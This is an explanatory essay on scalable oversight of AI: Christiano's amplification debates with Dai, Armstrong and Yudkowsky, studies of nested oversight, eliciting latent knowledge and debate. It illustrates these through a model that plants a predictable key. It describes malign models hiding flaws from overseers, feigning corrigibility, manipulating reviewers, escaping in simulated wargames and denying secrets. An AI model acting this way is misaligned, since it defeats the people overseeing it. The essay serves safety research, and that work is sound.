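Dai wasn't satisfied with "reasonably high probability", because the probability applies to a model picked at random from some distribution. He imagined an overseer that judges every model in the distribution correctly except the one it is actually training. With 10,000 possible models, this overseer would judge 99.99% of them correctly. It would satisfy the performance guarantee and still produce a malign model.

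Because training selects for failures that the overseer misses, an overseer is more likely to misjudge a model it trained than one trained by another overseer.

Christiano replied that he had no such distribution of possible models in mind. About half of the team's tasks would be to verify that the current model is benign, and the rest would be to evaluate its actions. An overseer that always misjudged the current model would fail at about half of its work, so it couldn't perform well on average. Because the current model changes during training, he would rely on an online guarantee over the whole sequence of verifying the model at time 0, then at time 1, and so on.

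That defeats the counterexample as Dai stated it, since the overseer can no longer hide its one important failure among 9,999 irrelevant successes. The remaining difficulty is knowing when the overseer has failed. Christiano says the loss (the penalty for errors) is measured during training, because the full team evaluates a random sample of A's answers. This catches mistakes that the team would notice on a slower, more careful look. But if the whole team thinks a predictable key generator is sound, an answer that calls the model benign will get full marks, so the online guarantee limits only the errors that the team can see.

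An online guarantee also cannot ensure that the overseer is better than the best model in its comparison class. It bounds only the overseer's regret, which is its shortfall against that model, so if every model in the class is a bad overseer, a bad overseer can meet the guarantee. Christiano therefore needs the verification task to be "not too hard", which he explains roughly as follows.

1. If H's way of splitting up tasks is a good one, the team can succeed at a task that isn't too hard as long as A can answer subquestions that aren't too hard.
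2. Some model that training could find answers those subquestions well on average, and A's total performance won't fall far short of that model's.
3. So if the company keeps giving the team the task and training A on the subquestions that arise, A eventually answers them well on average, and the team succeeds on average.
4. This still works if the task changes over time, provided that one learnable model could cope with the entire sequence.

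Dai asked how anyone would know that such a learnable model exists, since the current model might move during training into a region where no learnable model could verify it. Christiano agreed that he needs an argument that the overseer's job is manageable. He said that otherwise he wouldn't worry about worst-case performance, because adversarial training, in which developers train the model on bad inputs they find, would probably work fine.

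His general strategy is to assume that machine learning can do something impactful and then argue that doing it safely isn't much harder. At the payments company, this would mean that if training can produce a model able to plant a predictable key, it can also produce a checker able to recognise one. That seems plausible for most bugs but doubtful for the fixed number in the key generator, because recovering a secret is much harder than planting one.

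### How much of the training has to be safe

If the team keeps finding nothing wrong, Christiano hopes to conclude that the model is benign during most steps of training. Dai asked what "most" meant and why it would be good enough. If it means 99% and there are more than 100 steps, the model could still be malign during some of them.

Christiano gave two answers. First, once the company has a model that seems fine, it can stop training the model and test it for much longer. Second, any model probably has some chance of behaving malignly on a given input because of its internal randomness, so developers will need protection against occasional lapses anyway, perhaps by making several models check one another.

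Freezing the model helps because the company then needs only one good model at the end instead of 10,000 good models in a row, and because a frozen model can't learn from the extra tests how to pass them. But freezing doesn't undo what the model learned beforehand, and the company will have chosen this model because it passed. Longer testing mostly removes accidental misses, so it leaves the 1% in the right-hand column of the table unchanged. The protection against occasional lapses has the same weakness, because a second model can veto a bad change only if it recognises that the change is bad.

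Dai also pointed out that a limit on total error allows long runs of mistakes. If the team's total shortfall is 1,000 below the limit, it could get the next 1,000 verifications wrong without exceeding the limit. Christiano agreed, and said that 1,001 tests would then be enough and would probably take only a tiny fraction of the training time. That works if the company knows how much error the limit still allows, but he had said earlier that nobody knows the exact limit. His Arbital essay *Online guarantees and AI control* says that a traditional online guarantee is probably not enough on its own for most uses in AI control.

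By the end of the exchange, Christiano had a good case that a fallible overseer can still enforce the control guarantee. His case requires that the overseer can learn the task, that its misses don't persist across tests, and that someone can tell when it has missed something. None of these conditions holds for failures inside a company's blind spot.

### Aligned at what, and with what powers?

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, doubted that a round of the loop could preserve alignment at all. He thought an AI is aligned (acts in people's interests) only for certain tasks and at certain levels of power. A spam filter, for example, is aligned as long as it can't influence who sends or receives messages.

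Let T[n] be the tasks that A[n] attempts and P[n] the courses of action open to it. Armstrong accepts that some process can probably ensure the following:

$$A[n]\text{ aligned on }(T[n],P[n])\;\Rightarrow\;A[n+1]\text{ aligned on }(T[n],P[n])$$

But the company wants to use the new model for bigger jobs and give it more freedom, so it needs something else:

$$A[n]\text{ aligned on }(T[n],P[n])\;\Rightarrow\;A[n+1]\text{ aligned on }(T[n+1],P[n+1])$$

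Suppose A[4] suggests edits to the company's web pages, and A[5] will redesign the key system and install its own code. Reviewers who confirm that A[5] edits web pages as safely as A[4] did learn little about how it will handle the keys.

Armstrong also worried that in later rounds H would depend on copies of the model to summarise information and predict the results of each option. The copies could steer H towards almost any decision by their choice of wording, without saying anything false. In one of his scenarios, H runs several copies on a problem and stops as soon as one offers a plan that H likes. Distillation then favours whatever produces a likeable plan fastest, which repeats the selection effect from ordinary training at every round. After a few rounds the models are very good at manipulating H, and H would have to use those same models to investigate any manipulation.

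In Christiano's defense, Dai pointed out that Armstrong had written as if the loop must pass on a set of values, but Christiano wants it to pass on corrigibility, meaning that each model tries to help its user and keep the user in control. A model that had learned slightly wrong values might manipulate H into accepting them, but intuitively, it would take a bigger error in learning corrigibility to cause such manipulation. Dai added that this advantage might turn out not to be real. Armstrong remained doubtful, partly because corrigibility doesn't resolve people's inconsistent values, though Christiano couldn't see why that would be a problem for corrigibility.

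Corrigibility answers part of the objection, because the control guarantee already covers any input and so doesn't need restating whenever the tasks change. But the company's evidence for that guarantee is narrower. Until reviewers trust A[5], they can watch it only on the tasks and with the powers that they dare to give it. Armstrong's gap between (T[n], P[n]) and (T[n+1], P[n+1]) therefore reappears as a gap between what they tested and what they need to know.

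### A small risk in every round

Even if each round is fairly safe, the risk builds up. Let ε be the chance that a round introduces a corruption that nobody detects, given that the earlier rounds were clean. The chance that a chain is still clean after N rounds is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^N$$

With ε = 0.01 and N = 100, (1 − ε)^N is about 0.37. So about 63% of such chains would contain at least one undetected corruption, although each round has only a 1% chance of one.

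| Undetected corruption per round | Chains still clean after 10 rounds | Chains still clean after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% |

A shared blind spot can produce figures like these. If training yields a malign model in half of all rounds and the tests can never catch 2% of malign models, the corruption rate is 0.5 × 0.02, or 1% per round. If training yields a malign model in a tenth of rounds and the tests can never catch 1% of them, the rate is 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.1% per round. Better training and better tests both lower the rate, so the company can make up for weakness in one with strength in the other.

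The table assumes that ε stays the same from round to round. If one hidden fact about the company's method gave every round the same outcome, a chain that stayed clean in the first round would stay clean in the rest, so with a 1% risk in the first round, up to 99% of chains could stay clean throughout. But ε could also rise, because later models are more capable and the reviewers depend on them more.

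The calculation also assumes that a corrupted chain never recovers. Christiano's intuition is that corrigibility tends to improve from round to round, because a corrigible model wants its overseer to find and fix its defects. Suppose ε is 1% and each round repairs a corrupted chain with probability r. The share of corrupted chains then settles at

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon+r}$$

which is about 2% when r is 0.5, however many rounds the company runs.

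That would be an excellent result, and it may be realistic for benign defects. A model that has become slightly careless about reporting its doubts may still help the engineers find the cause. But a malign model has reason to keep r low by hiding the defect from its overseer and training its successor to do the same. One participant in the discussion expected it to be much easier to arrive at models that pretend to be corrigible until they are able to stop than at models that really are corrigible. r also can't be high for a corruption in everyone's blind spot, because somebody has to notice it first.

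### Measuring a chain of overseers

Per-round figures like 1% are invented. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate success rates from experiments. They had language models play games in which an overseer, the Guard, tries to stop an opponent, the Houdini, from getting away with something. They gave each model separate ratings for its skill in the two roles, using the Elo system from chess. A Guard with rating E_G beats a Houdini with rating E_H with probability

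$$p=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}$$

A Guard 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time. The paper uses ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, as its measure of general ability, and then measures how skill in each role rises with it.

Their model of nested oversight starts with a trusted Guard and a Houdini that is much more capable. The chain climbs the gap in n equal steps. The first Guard oversees a slightly stronger model, which becomes the Guard for the next one, and so on up to the target. Oversight succeeds only if the Guard wins at every step, so the chance of success is a product:

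$$P_{\text{success}}=p_1\times p_2\times\cdots\times p_n$$

Adding steps makes each contest easier but also means more contests must be won. In one of the paper's examples, the target is 500 points above the first Guard in general ability, each point of general ability adds a point of skill in either role, and a Guard has a 200-point advantage over an equally able Houdini.

With one step, the Guard faces an opponent 300 points better at the game and has a 15% chance of winning. With two steps, each opponent is 50 points better, so the Guard has a 43% chance of winning each contest and an 18% chance of winning both. With three, the Guard has a 55% chance of winning each contest but only a 16% chance of winning all three. Two steps work best, but oversight still fails more than 80% of the time.

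Engels and colleagues applied this to four games and picked the best number of steps for each.

| Game | The Guard's job | How general ability affects skill | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Judges improve, debaters stay level | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Five villagers find the one player secretly eliminating them | Both improve, villagers faster | 13.5% |
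| Backdoor Code | Flag a program with a hidden fault | Both improve, attackers faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping a fictional company | Guards improve, the AI stays level | 9.4% |

The 400-point gap in general ability would mean people prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times in eleven. The estimates generally fall as the gap widens.

Debate's 51.7% is barely above guessing, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. Random play almost never wins the other games, so Debate's much higher figure does not mean that debate is about five times as safe as reviewing code.

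Backdoor Code is the closest to the payments company's problem. The Houdini altered a Python program so that it still passed its original tests but gave a wrong result on an input the Houdini had chosen. The Guard then inspected the code with its comments removed. More capable models succeeded more often as attackers because more of their altered programs worked, not because their working backdoors were more likely to fool the Guard. The faults were often obvious to people, and none had to be as subtle as a predictable key.

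The 10.0% estimate for this game is also hard to reconcile with the games as played, where even the strongest attackers did little better than 50% against the weakest Guards. A likely explanation is that the estimate extends the fitted lines to models stronger than any in the experiment. Engels and colleagues assume that skill keeps rising along those lines.

The Wargames figure does not mean that a real AI would have a 90% chance of escaping. The Houdini and the Guard each submitted lists of actions over five simulated months, and a third model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, narrated the results and decided whether the AI had escaped. Writing an escape plan that a narrator accepts is much easier than carrying one out. On the other hand, the opponents in all four games were ordinary models instructed to play a part. A model that became deceptive through training might be harder to catch.

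Engels and colleagues tested only single contests and multiplied the results to estimate how a chain would perform. They acknowledge that real steps may depend on one another in ways that compound errors or reduce them. They also consider what happens if developers repeat the whole process and any failure means permanent loss of control. At Debate's 51.7% success rate, three repetitions would all succeed about 14% of the time.

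The experiments also leave out the retraining that a real chain would need. In the model of nested oversight, a Houdini that loses to a Guard becomes the trusted Guard at the next step. Losing the game would not make a real AI trustworthy, because it only means that the AI's backdoor was found. The company would have to retrain the AI and then check whether it had stopped planting backdoors or had learned to hide them better. Dai wanted the detection guarantee for that check.

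## Can many limited overseers recognise together what none recognises alone?

The detection guarantee that Wei Dai found missing requires an overseer that can recognise anything the model it trains might do wrong. At the payments company, no engineer, and no AI model the engineers trust, can recognise a predictable key. Christiano hoped to create this ability by combining overseers into groups. Members of a group can vote, which cancels out random errors, and they can split a dangerous question into pieces too small to mislead any of them. Neither method helps with a flaw that no member would recognise. To catch such a flaw, the group needs access to what the trained model knows.

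### What voting can fix

Suppose eleven engineers review every change, each gives the wrong verdict 20% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong only when six or more of them err, and the chance of that is

$$\sum_{k=6}^{11}\binom{11}{k}\,0.2^{k}\,0.8^{11-k}\approx 0.012$$

or about 1.2%. If the engineers all err on the same changes, the majority is wrong 20% of the time and the company has paid ten people for nothing. A smaller shared blind spot sets a floor, as it does for repeated tests: if one change in twenty fools every engineer, the majority is wrong at least 5% of the time.

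Majority voting can even make detection worse. If each engineer independently has a 20% chance of catching a well-disguised flaw, a majority of eleven would catch it only 1.2% of the time. Letting any single objection block a change would raise the detection probability to 91%. But if each engineer also objects to 20% of sound changes, the same rule would block 91% of those too.

Independence is rare in practice, at least among programmers. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N version programming* (2026) counts how often separately written programs for the same job fail on the same input, and compares this with how often they would if their failures were independent.

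| Programs | Shared failures expected if independent | Shared failures found |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 127 | 1,255 |
| Written by language models, in Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| Written by language models, in Python | 57 | 424 |
| Written by language models, in Rust | 6 | 424 |

The counts include every input on which two or more programs failed, so the majority of a large set of programs may often still have been right. But the excess is 7- to 71-fold, which suggests that separate authors make similar mistakes. Dung and Mai raise the same question about safety techniques in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. Developers who doubt each technique often combine several, but the combination protects them only to the extent that the techniques fail under different conditions.

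### Reliability amplification

Christiano needs something like voting because teams are less reliable than their members. If each of ten agents has a 1% chance of behaving badly, and one bad agent can spoil the team's work, the team fails 9.6% of the time, and a team built from such teams fails more often still. Reliability amplification is the problem of combining agents that usually behave well into a group that behaves well more often than its members do.

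His proposal uses three agents. They talk for a while, each proposes an action, and each then approves as many of the three proposals as it likes. The group takes the proposal with the most approvals and breaks ties at random. Let ε be the chance that an agent is malign, and q the chance that a lone malign agent gets its proposal through against two good ones. If two malign agents always win, then for small ε

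$$P(\text{bad action})\approx 3\varepsilon q+3\varepsilon^{2}$$

When ε is 1%, good agents who can't tell good proposals from bad leave q at one third, and the group fails about 1% of the time, no better than a single agent. If they lower q to 10%, the group fails about 0.33% of the time. So the scheme only helps if its members are at least slightly better than chance at recognising a bad proposal.

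This problem is much easier in ordinary computing, where a computer can run a calculation three times and take the majority answer because all the correct runs agree. Agents writing a key generator, by contrast, might have 99 sound designs to choose from and one unsound one. If agents with different sound designs can't recognise each other's as sound, they can't pick out the unsound design, and the failure rate stays at 1%. Long projects are harder still, because once the group adopts one agent's first step, the others may not know the plan behind it and so can't take over if that agent goes wrong. Christiano also assumes that the agents are about equally able, since a malign superintelligence arguing with two people would have far too much influence.

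All this discussion costs time that the agents could have spent on the task. Say that building a team adds Δ′ to its capability and multiplies its failure rate by R′, while a round of reliability amplification subtracts Δ and divides the failure rate by R. Cancelling the lost reliability takes log R′ / log R rounds, so the combination makes progress only if

$$\frac{\Delta'}{\log R'}>\frac{\Delta}{\log R}$$

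If a team fails ten times as often as its members and each round of voting cuts failures to a third, every team needs about 2.1 rounds of voting to bring its failure rate back down to that of its members. Each round must then lose less than 48% of the capability the team gained. Christiano thought this quite plausible but not certain.

Richard Möhn, an independent researcher whom Christiano funded, studied whether errors grow or shrink in the loop of amplification and distillation. He took the program from Christiano and colleagues' toy experiments, made the overseer fail at chosen rates, and looked at how this affected learning. One result that encouraged him was that the distilled model became more reliable than the overseer that trained it. This can happen when errors are scattered, because a model that fits the general pattern of many answers will smooth over the occasional wrong one.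 If the overseer made the same error every time, the model would learn it as part of the pattern.

The experiments deserve very little weight. Möhn used a tiny model and easy tasks so he could run everything on his own machine, and he wrote that his other results either confirmed that he understood the code or were useless because of his mistakes. He had planned to repeat the work with reinforcement learning, where Christiano expected an occasional overseer failure to do less harm. But his funding ran out after nine months, two funds rejected his applications, and he left the field (Möhn, 2020, *I'm leaving AI alignment*).

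### Splitting a question so that it can't mislead

Voting fails when the same input misleads every judge. Christiano imagines an argument clever enough to persuade him to sabotage a joint project. If ten copies of him read it, all ten would sabotage the project. He calls such an input an attack, and security amplification is the problem of building a group that is harder to attack than its members.

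A group might resist a persuasive attack by splitting the work so that no member reads the whole attack. For example, a change to the key generator might come with three pages of persuasive commentary arguing that the fixed number is standard and needs no review. The group would ask one member whether a named standard contains this number and another whether the keys depend on it, without showing either of them the commentary.

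To make this precise, Christiano measures how complex a query is. Let μ(Q) be the chance that a careful, well-meaning person, asked to invent a query at random, comes up with Q. The complexity of Q is then

$$k(Q)=-\log \mu(Q)$$

A common question has low complexity, while three pages of tailored persuasion have high complexity. Let k_A be the complexity of the simplest attack on one person, and k₀ the complexity of questions too simple to split further. If k₀ is below k_A, and splitting always produces simpler pieces, the group can reduce every dangerous query to harmless ones. The simplest attack on the group is then more complex than the simplest attack on any member, and a group made of such groups is safer still.

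Pieces should usually be simpler because many different questions contain the same piece. "When did this happen?" could come up while answering a question about the Great Depression or one about the Spanish flu. One way to invent a random query is to invent a larger one and take one of its N pieces. If the person does this half the time, a piece Q′ has

$$\mu(Q')\ge \frac{1}{2N}\sum_i \mu(Q_i)$$

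where the Q_i are all the queries that contain it. With N = 16, Q′ is simpler than the query it came from as long as all the Q_i together are more than 32 times as likely as that query. In other words, the piece must discard about five bits of information about the whole.

People can test the other requirement, that simple questions are safe. One person inventing a query every 30 seconds during working hours would produce about 200,000 a year, so ten people could test two million, and they could cover more by choosing promising candidates. Christiano felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ random queries contain no attack on a careful overseer, and fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰. These figures correspond to about 27 and 100 bits, so the threshold for danger would lie somewhere between them.

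He listed further assumptions that nobody has established, including that a group of corrigible members is itself corrigible. The scheme also loses skills that depend on seeing the whole. A translator allowed to see only a few words at a time translates worse, and after enough rounds the group may know no French and can only suggest looking things up in a dictionary. A cryptographer's feeling that an entire design looks wrong would also be lost. Amplification also faces a problem better known from debate, that of long arguments whose flaw nobody can feasibly locate.

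For the payments company, the main limit of splitting the code is that it protects reviewers from bad persuasion but gives them no new knowledge. If the secret behind the fixed number isn't in the code, no way of dividing the code will reveal it.

### Does the overseer know what the model knows?

The model that chose the fixed number knows whether it worked backwards from a secret. Informed oversight is the problem of giving its overseer that knowledge. Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes a strong agent B that oversees a weaker agent A and gives each action y a reward B(y). B wants A to do well by some measure U. If B's reward is as good an estimate of U(y) as A could make, A does best by U when it maximises its reward. This condition is hard to meet even when B is smarter than A, because A knows how it chose the action, whereas B would have to work that out from the action itself.

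William Saunders, in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, proposes to make up for a low detection probability with a heavy penalty. If a forbidden action gains the model g points of reward and the overseer catches it with probability p, a penalty P deters it when

$$pP>g$$

If the gain is 1 point and the chance of detection is one in 1,000, the penalty must be more than 1,000 points. Saunders borrows the idea from the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who thought punishment should grow as it becomes less certain.

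This could work for a flaw that reviewers sometimes catch, provided the model can take the penalty into account. But training changes a model through the penalties it actually receives, and a model that tries the flaw ten times would have only a 1% chance of receiving one. False alarms on one in 1,000 sound changes would also penalise an honest model, on average, by as much as a dishonest model gains from the flaw.

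Predictable keys are harder still. The overseer has a nonzero chance of detection because it could guess the secret, but for a 256-bit secret that chance is about 1 in 10⁷⁷ per guess. The penalty would therefore have to be around 10⁷⁷ points, which exceeds the maximum of about 3 × 10³⁸ for the single-precision numbers common in training software.

### Ascription universality

Christiano tried to define an overseer that would not depend on luck. He calls an overseer ascription universal if its answers already reflect everything that anyone could reasonably say the trained model believes.

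A neural network doesn't come with a list of beliefs, so the definition covers every reasonable way of ascribing them. An observer could take the model's answers at face value. The observer could also watch a chess program choose moves, assume that it wants to win, and infer what it believes about the position. If a program outputs 1 for a prime number and would have output 0 had the number not been prime, the observer could say that the program knows the number is prime. An overseer's judgments must be at least as good as the beliefs that any of these methods would ascribe to the model.

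Write 𝔼 for the company's own expectations, 𝔼¹ for the overseer's and 𝔼² for the beliefs ascribed to the model. The overseer dominates the model if, for every bounded quantity X and every sufficiently simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[X\mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}^1,\mathbb{E}^2)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}^1[X]\mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}^1,\mathbb{E}^2)\big]$$

The engineers learn that the overseer puts the chance that the keys are predictable at 1%, while the model's inner workings amount to an estimate of 95%. If the overseer dominates the model, the engineers should stay at 1%, because the overseer has already taken into account all the information in the model. Most engineers would be alarmed and move a long way towards 95%, and they'd be right to, so their overseer isn't good enough by this definition.

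An overseer that passed would provide the missing detection. On any sensible reading, a model that plants a secret believes it can work out the keys, so a universal overseer would believe this too. Christiano gives almost the same example in answer to a question: if a model designs a computer with a backdoor that will actually work, the overseer knows about it. The overseer only has to know what the model knows, so it needs no list of possible harmful actions or definition of a malign failure.

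Universality gives no protection when the model also lacks the information needed to recognise a flaw. If a model seeds cryptographic keys with the time of day and has no information that this is insecure, there is nothing hidden for the overseer to share, and ordinary testing has to catch the mistake.

The definition is also subjective. It requires only that the company not expect the model to fool the overseer, which is weaker than requiring that the model be unable to. Christiano accepts this. He argues that people worry about AI because they expect something bad to happen, so a method that removes the reason for expecting it addresses the worry. But the definition would be a poor basis for a certificate, because engineers who know no cryptography could sincerely expect no trouble from an overseer that knows none either.

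No fixed overseer can dominate every possible model, so the overseer has to grow with the model it trains. Christiano's usual candidate is HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), a person who can question copies of herself, each of whom can consult further copies. He assumes that, for some modest k, HCH with a budget of kN dominates any computation that HCH could simulate with a budget of N.

### Ramanujan and other hard cases

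In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, Alex Zhu tests this on Srinivasa Ramanujan, the Indian mathematician famous for sudden insights he couldn't explain. In one story, a friend read him a puzzle about a street of 50 to 500 houses, numbered from 1, where the house numbers to the left of one house have the same sum as those to its right. The answer is house 204 on a street of 288. Ramanujan replied at once with a continued fraction that gave every solution for streets of any length.

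Could a team of ordinary thinkers who split up questions know everything that a machine with insights like Ramanujan's knows? They could find house 204 by trying numbers. A reader commenting on Zhu's post doubts that Ramanujan thought so differently from other great mathematicians, and suggests that anyone who can imitate today's best could imitate him. The reader may be right about Ramanujan, but the argument is less reassuring when applied to a neural network.

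Christiano answers that the team may trust an intuition because it has worked before. If the machine's claims have held up whenever anyone could prove or refute them, the team can treat "this machine's claims are true" as a well-supported regularity and apply it to the next claim. But a machine might tell the truth to earn trust that it plans to exploit later. Until it does, its record is identical to an honest machine's, so to know what the machine knows, the team must learn something that its answers don't show.

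One commenter guessed that the team would have to reverse-engineer the machine, and doubted that a budget of kN would be enough. If the work of reverse engineering grew with the square of the machine's size, a machine 1,000 times larger would take a million times as much work to oversee. Christiano replies that the overseer needs only the machine's factual knowledge, not a full account of how it works. That is less work, but nobody knows by how much.

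Knowledge stored only in a model's trained weights raises the same problem in a more ordinary form. Training searches a vast number of possible programs and keeps one that predicts well, often without anyone knowing why it does. Christiano considers several things such a program might be doing.

If it reasons from a few axioms, the team can notice that the axioms explain the training data, conclude they are probably true, and follow the same deductions. If it simulates, atom by atom, a room containing two people, Alice and Bob, the simulation may imply a good deal about them while representing only atoms. The team then needs a bridging hypothesis that connects the atoms to the people. He hopes this hypothesis is not much harder to find than the simulation was.

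Christiano's worst case is a program that uses an alien method with no comprehensible argument behind it. In his example, the program forecasts the stock market by solving for a large table of numbers and reading off one entry. The other entries also seem to encode beliefs about the world, and the team must work out what they are and whether to trust them. A suitable interpretation might explain both why the table obeys certain rules and why its forecasts come true, which would be evidence for that interpretation. Christiano calls this discussion pretty speculative, and says that opaque computations that "just work" worry him much more than AIs that deliberately design other AIs.

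### Yudkowsky's objections

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), doubts that small pieces of thought can be combined in the right way at all. His *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018) begins with the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person who speaks only English follows written rules for answering messages in Chinese. Searle argued that since the person doesn't understand Chinese, neither does the room. Yudkowsky thinks the room as a whole can understand Chinese, but that the person inside has no way to order the dinner he wants. Similarly, a thousand honest workers could carry out the steps of a computation that does something terrible, and their honesty wouldn't prevent it because none of them can see what the steps are for.

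Yudkowsky's test case is Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that uses information about how slopes change without writing out the full table of second derivatives. The workers know arithmetic, live for one day, and are bright enough to learn algebra by evening. He doesn't see how any number of them could invent this method unless they were running a bigger mind's program without understanding it.

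Christiano agrees that good parts don't guarantee a good whole. But he argues that misalignment comes from particular optimisation pressures, so a team can stay safe if it starts with agents free of harmful optimisation and combines them without adding any. He thinks the two of them differ on whether small steps can produce great understanding because they disagree about how far thinking can be divided up. He proposes to settle this by finding simple tasks on which they expect different results.

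Yudkowsky's "X-and-only-X" objection bears most directly on undetected failures. It is easy to check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube (X), but much harder to check that it does only that and doesn't also manipulate the computer's memory to send mobile-phone signals (Y). The payments company can likewise test that a generator produces varied keys, but not that it was designed for nothing else. A developer can therefore train a system against a test for X, but has no such test for X and only X.

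Yudkowsky saw one attractive solution, a perfect imitation of a trustworthy person, which would write programs exactly as that person does, with no hidden additions. An imitation that only passes for human in conversation gives no such assurance, because it may contain anything that people can't detect. But an AI able to imitate someone perfectly would need all of that person's abilities on top of its own, so the company would have to control a very powerful AI before the safety scheme could begin.

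Christiano also thinks perfect imitation is implausible, and never meant to rely on it. To handle hidden extras such as Y, he would use informed oversight, in which a smarter overseer sees enough of the model's reasoning to notice them. He would also use methods for finding the inputs on which the model would behave worst. He calls both problems hard, and says that if either proved impossible, "I'll be largely convinced that I'm doomed." His reply to X-and-only-X therefore depends on the ability that universality was meant to define.

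The two also agree that the amount of computation the scheme needs matters. Yudkowsky had understood one version to need a million models checking one another. Christiano, who had since become pessimistic about that version, said even a tenfold slowdown would be almost hopeless. An overseer that uses ten times as much computation as the model is still practical if it grades fewer than one action in ten.

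### Eliciting latent knowledge

In late 2021 ARC, the research centre Christiano founded, restated informed oversight as a problem that does not involve teams. Its report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, by Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras and machinery. The AI's predictor takes a plan for operating the vault and predicts what the cameras will show. People approve plans that end with the diamond on screen. But under some plans a thief takes the diamond and leaves a picture of it in front of the camera. A good predictor represents the theft somewhere in its internal state, even though the video it predicts shows nothing wrong.

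ARC wants to train a second model, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" People can supply the right answers only for cases that they understand. On those cases, two very different reporters score equally well:

- The direct translator says what the predictor knows.
- The human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe, and says that.

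They disagree only when the video fools people, and in those cases the training data contains either no answer or the wrong one. The same problem would arise with a reporter trained on the payments company's reviews. If asked whether keys are predictable, it could get full marks by giving the answer the engineers would give.

ARC looked for a training method that would produce the translator even in the worst case. It would propose a method and then try to describe a situation in which the method produced the simulator. For instance, developers could penalise complicated reporters, on the theory that translating is simpler than simulating a person. That fails if the predictor's concepts are so unlike human ones that translating them is more complicated than simulating a person. In early 2022 ARC offered prizes for new ideas, received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, but no proposal solved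 the problem. Some of ARC's later work is on detecting when a model produces a good-looking result for an unusual reason, which doesn't require a reporter.

Other researchers have tried easier versions on real language models. Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked inside models for a signal that, like truth, gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to 1. Answers read from this signal were somewhat more accurate than the models' own outputs. But many things besides truth have that property. Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, added a character's opinion to the prompts and found that the method could pick out the opinion instead, which is a small-scale version of the human simulator's mistake.

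Labelled examples help probes find correct answers inside a model. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen and colleagues trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt. Probes trained on prompts without Bob, where the models answered truthfully, recovered 89% of the lost ability to tell true from false, and 75% on questions harder than any the probes were trained on. This is evidence that a model can represent the right answer while giving the wrong one, and that a probe can sometimes find it. But the researchers knew the right answers and had created the errors themselves.

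Results from 2025 are stronger but have the same gap. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues caught 95–99% of deceptive answers from a large open model while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary conversations, but still judged the probes too weak to be a robust defence. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński and colleagues trained models to use a secret while denying that they had one. One of the most effective ways to extract the secret was to write the first words of the model's answer and let the model finish. In both studies, the experimenters could check the result against a secret or lie they already knew about.

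ARC's original problem, finding a method that works even in the worst case, remains open in 2026. Probes are useful in the meantime, but a company that relies on one needs to know how well it detects the failures that its people can't label. Planted flaws may be a poor basis for estimating this, because the probe that Wen and colleagues tried recognised planted flaws but hardly any that training had produced.

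## Does a debate between AIs expose what the judge would miss?

Probes are meant to extract information from a model's internal state. In a debate, an opposing model has an incentive to reveal that information, so the judge doesn't have to find the flaw. An engineer at the payments company who would never notice that a key generator is predictable could still check an opposing AI's prediction of the next ten keys against the keys the generator then produces. This check requires no knowledge of cryptography, but the opposing AI must somehow have learned the secret.

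Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the basic game in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AIs, Alice and Bob, each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person judges which of them said the most true and useful things, and the game is zero-sum. In one example, the question is where to go on holiday, and Alice says Alaska while Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes two weeks. The judge may not have thought of the passport or the express service, but once neither side has anything to add, the judge only has to assess the last point.

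The full case for an answer is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, and a debate follows a single path through it. If both sides choose their best reply at every turn, the result of that path is evidence about the whole tree. The same idea works for a long calculation. Suppose Alice reports the result of 1,000 steps. She also states the result after 500, Bob says which half contains a mistake, she states the result at the midpoint of that half, and so on. After ten rounds, or twenty for a million steps, they disagree about one step, which the judge checks.

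### What perfect debaters could prove

Irving and colleagues made this precise with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory they take to solve. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If one AI proposes solutions and H checks them, H can judge the problems in the class NP. In a debate about a question q, Alice can win if

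$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2\cdots\; H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,\ldots)=1$$

In words, Alice has an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever Bob replies (x₁), she has an answer (x₂), and so on until H rules for her. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The theorem is that, when the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge with whom optimal play produces the right answer.

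Debate's guarantee depends heavily on the assumption of optimal play, which lets both debaters compute without limit. With unlimited computation, Bob could recover the secret behind the fixed number in the key generator, but a real debater could not. Irving and colleagues suggest letting each debater see the other's internal activations, which they expect to make deliberate lies easy to discover, though not necessarily easy to refute. Bob might then find the secret, if the activations still contain it and he can interpret them.

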